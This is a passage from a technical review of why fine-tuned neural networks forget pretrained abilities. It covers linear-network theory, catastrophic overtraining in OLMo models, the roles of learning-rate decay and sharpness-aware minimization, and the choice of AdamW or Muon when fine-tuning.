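| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $c$ near 0, $\lambda$ near 1 | Many features, mostly pretrained ones |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $c$ or $\gamma$ very large | Many features, old or new |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\lambda$ near $-1$, $\gamma$ near 0 | Few features, old or new |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate values | Few features, mostly pretrained ones |

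The last regime is a compromise, because no setting gives both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest preference for pretrained ones. The formula shows how the relative scale controls this compromise. With $c = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0$ and a pretrained weight of 1, the penalties are:

| $\lambda$ | Weight of 1 on a pretrained feature | Weight of 0.5 on each of two pretrained features | Weight of 1 on a new feature |
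|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.61 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 2.95 |
| −0.99 | 2.15 | 1.81 | 5.26 |

At $\lambda = 0.99$, the penalty for a new feature is 21 times the penalty for a pretrained one, and splitting a weight between two pretrained features halves the penalty. At $\lambda = -0.99$, the penalty for a new feature is still 2.4 times as large, but splitting reduces the penalty by only 16%. A small first layer at initialization therefore lets fine-tuning reuse pretrained features while narrowing them down to the few the new task needs.

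Lowering $\lambda$ made fine-tuning more accurate when the target task used only a tenth of the pretrained features, but less accurate when it used all of them. When there was too little pretraining data to learn the original task exactly, a negative $\lambda$ could help even if both tasks used the same features, because the features still needed correcting. These predictions rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they matched simulations with 5,000 inputs.

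To test the idea in a deep network, Anguita pretrained an 18-layer ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of every stage but the last improved accuracy after fine-tuning. The different scales did not always rank in the same order, but the differences that broke the order were not statistically significant. After fine-tuning, the last layer's features varied in fewer directions than before, and nearly all of those directions came from pretraining. The theory predicts this for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. The experiment measured accuracy only on the two new classes, so it doesn't show whether the network forgot less about the other 98.

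Resetting the head also makes this setting different from the three-input example. If the head there is reset to zero before fine-tuning, the invariant gives axis-2 predictions of 0.73, 1.34 and 2.00 for pretrained heads of 2, 1 and 0.5. As the pretrained head grows and the first layer shrinks, the prediction approaches 0 with the reset but 1 without it, because a small first layer preserves the old function only together with the large head that compensates for it.

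### When more pretraining makes the tuned model worse

Longer pretraining usually gives a better model, but Springer and colleagues found that it can make the model worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

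Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance was similar to that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. When the model was instead tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, and only some of the old abilities got worse. The effect was not found in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

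The OLMo checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones were trained on more data but also had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra data.

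Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. Tuning the rate for each model helped in some cases, but performance on web text still eventually declined for four of the six datasets, including mathematics and code, and performance on the new task declined for two.

They also give an explanation based on two-layer linear networks, which learn the features of a task one at a time, strongest first. Let $\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the pretraining task and $\sigma_i^{\text{ft}}$ its strength in the new one. In the idealized version, a feature that pretraining has not yet learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, while a learned one moves to its new strength. With $n$ features learned, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is

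$$\sum_{i \le n}\left(\sigma_i^{\text{ft}} - \sigma_i^{\text{pre}}\right)^2 + \sum_{i > n}\left(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}\right)^2.$$

Learning one more feature in pretraining therefore raises the final loss whenever the new task needs that feature at more than twice its pretraining strength. Suppose two features have strengths 3 and 1 in pretraining and 3 and 2.5 in the new task. The final loss is 1 if pretraining stops after the first feature and 2.25 if it continues until the model learns both.

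But the network that stopped early never learns the second feature, so its loss on the new task is 6.25, while the other network's is zero. The linear theory explains how longer pretraining can increase forgetting, but in this example the network that forgets more has also learned more. The theory doesn't explain why OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

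Rofin and colleagues attribute catastrophic overtraining more to the falling learning rate $\eta$ in pretraining than to the number of tokens, and they explain the effect through sharpness, the loss's largest curvature in any direction. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, so the steps converge only if $h$ is below $2/\eta$. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about this threshold. Lowering $\eta$ raises the threshold, so the network can settle where the loss is sharper and the same fine-tuning steps do more damage.

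Computing exact sharpness takes too much computation for large models, so the researchers estimated it by adding noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Estimated sharpness rose over pretraining in all five language models they checked. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, after which the rate was lowered. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and jumped once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting and feature rotation during fine-tuning also jumped at that point in pretraining.

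Rofin and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. The small models trained by Springer and colleagues also complicate the account, since all of them finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. This result may still fit the account, because a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied how much of the run they spent lowering the learning rate. Lowering it over the final 20% gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over only the final 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting after tuning on code. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they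 made the pretrained model worse.

They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes. At each step, SAM shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. When models were compared at the same loss on the new code, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 for those pretrained with SAM and 0.5 for those pretrained with AdamW. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM wasn't simply acting like a shorter pretraining run.

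Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) roughly doubles the computation in each training step, but using it only near the end of pretraining kept much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, once with SAM and once with the usual optimizer. SAM gave a slightly worse base model, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. After tuning to about the same loss on the new data, the SAM model had forgotten 31% less when tuned on mathematics questions, 22% less on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less on instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting when the tuning data was about music.

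Forgetting depends only partly on sharpness. In the quadratic expansion of the old loss, it depends on how far the weights move and the curvature in that direction. Sharpness is an upper bound on that curvature, but fine-tuning may move the weights in a much flatter direction. In the three-input example, if the old loss is the sum of squared errors on the two source axes, its sharpness is $2(s^2 + 2/s^2)$, or 9, 6 and 16.5 for pretrained heads of 2, 1 and 0.5. The network with a head of 2 is sharper than the one with a head of 1, yet fine-tuning damages it less on axis 2. This is because fine-tuning mostly changes its weight for the new input, which is unused in the old data, so the old loss has zero curvature in that direction.

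Watts and colleagues therefore measured curvature along the path that fine-tuning actually took, and found that SAM and higher peak learning rates both lowered it. The expansion was accurate when the fine-tuning learning rate was low and pretraining was short. It increasingly overestimated forgetting as the fine-tuning learning rate or the length of pretraining increased, so it is least reliable in heavily pretrained models, where forgetting is worst.

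### Matching the pretraining optimizer

Liu and colleagues found that models forget least when tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain them. Their evidence comes mainly from two versions of GPT-2-small, one pretrained with AdamW and one with Muon. They tuned each model with both optimizers on instructions, mathematics and code. The pretraining optimizer gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in all six combinations of model and dataset. Neither optimizer is therefore better in general at preserving old abilities, at least in these models.

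Their explanation for AdamW, that its updates disturb sparse activations less, has a counterpart for Muon. For a weight update $\Delta W$ and a layer input $x$, the relevant bound is

$$\|\Delta W x\| \;\le\; \|\Delta W\|_{\text{op}}\,\|x\|.$$

Muon limits $\|\Delta W\|_{\text{op}}$, the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. The resulting bound on the change in a layer's output depends on the input's norm but not on its sparsity. Muon-pretrained models have denser activations, and AdamW loses its advantage on them.

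Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem, but they assume the link between optimizer and activations, which is the part that most needs explaining. They also assume that the bounds for both optimizers are nearly tight and that the loss on the new task changes linearly. The theorem holds only up to constant factors, and it concerns families of optimizers, so for a model pretrained with AdamW it would also support using other methods similar to AdamW.

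The experiments only partly support the link. Sparsity followed the predicted pattern across five pretraining optimizers, but the experiments compared forgetting only in models pretrained with AdamW or Muon. Those models could also differ in other ways that affect forgetting, such as sharpness. At 7 billion weights, the experiments covered only Llama-2, which was pretrained with AdamW, because no suitable model pretrained with Muon was available.

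Matching the optimizer can also make the new task harder to learn. The Muon-pretrained GPT-2 started with a lower loss on the mathematics data than the AdamW-pretrained one (3.20 against 3.51), but after each model was tuned with its own optimizer, the AdamW model had a slightly better trade-off. Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon memorizes examples before it learns the patterns in them. When they trained models on a mixture of normal and token-shuffled text, the Muon model recalled more of the shuffled text than the AdamW model (65.0% of next tokens against 55.8%) and slightly less of the normal text (88.9% against 90.1%). Early memorization would matter most when the fine-tuning dataset is small.
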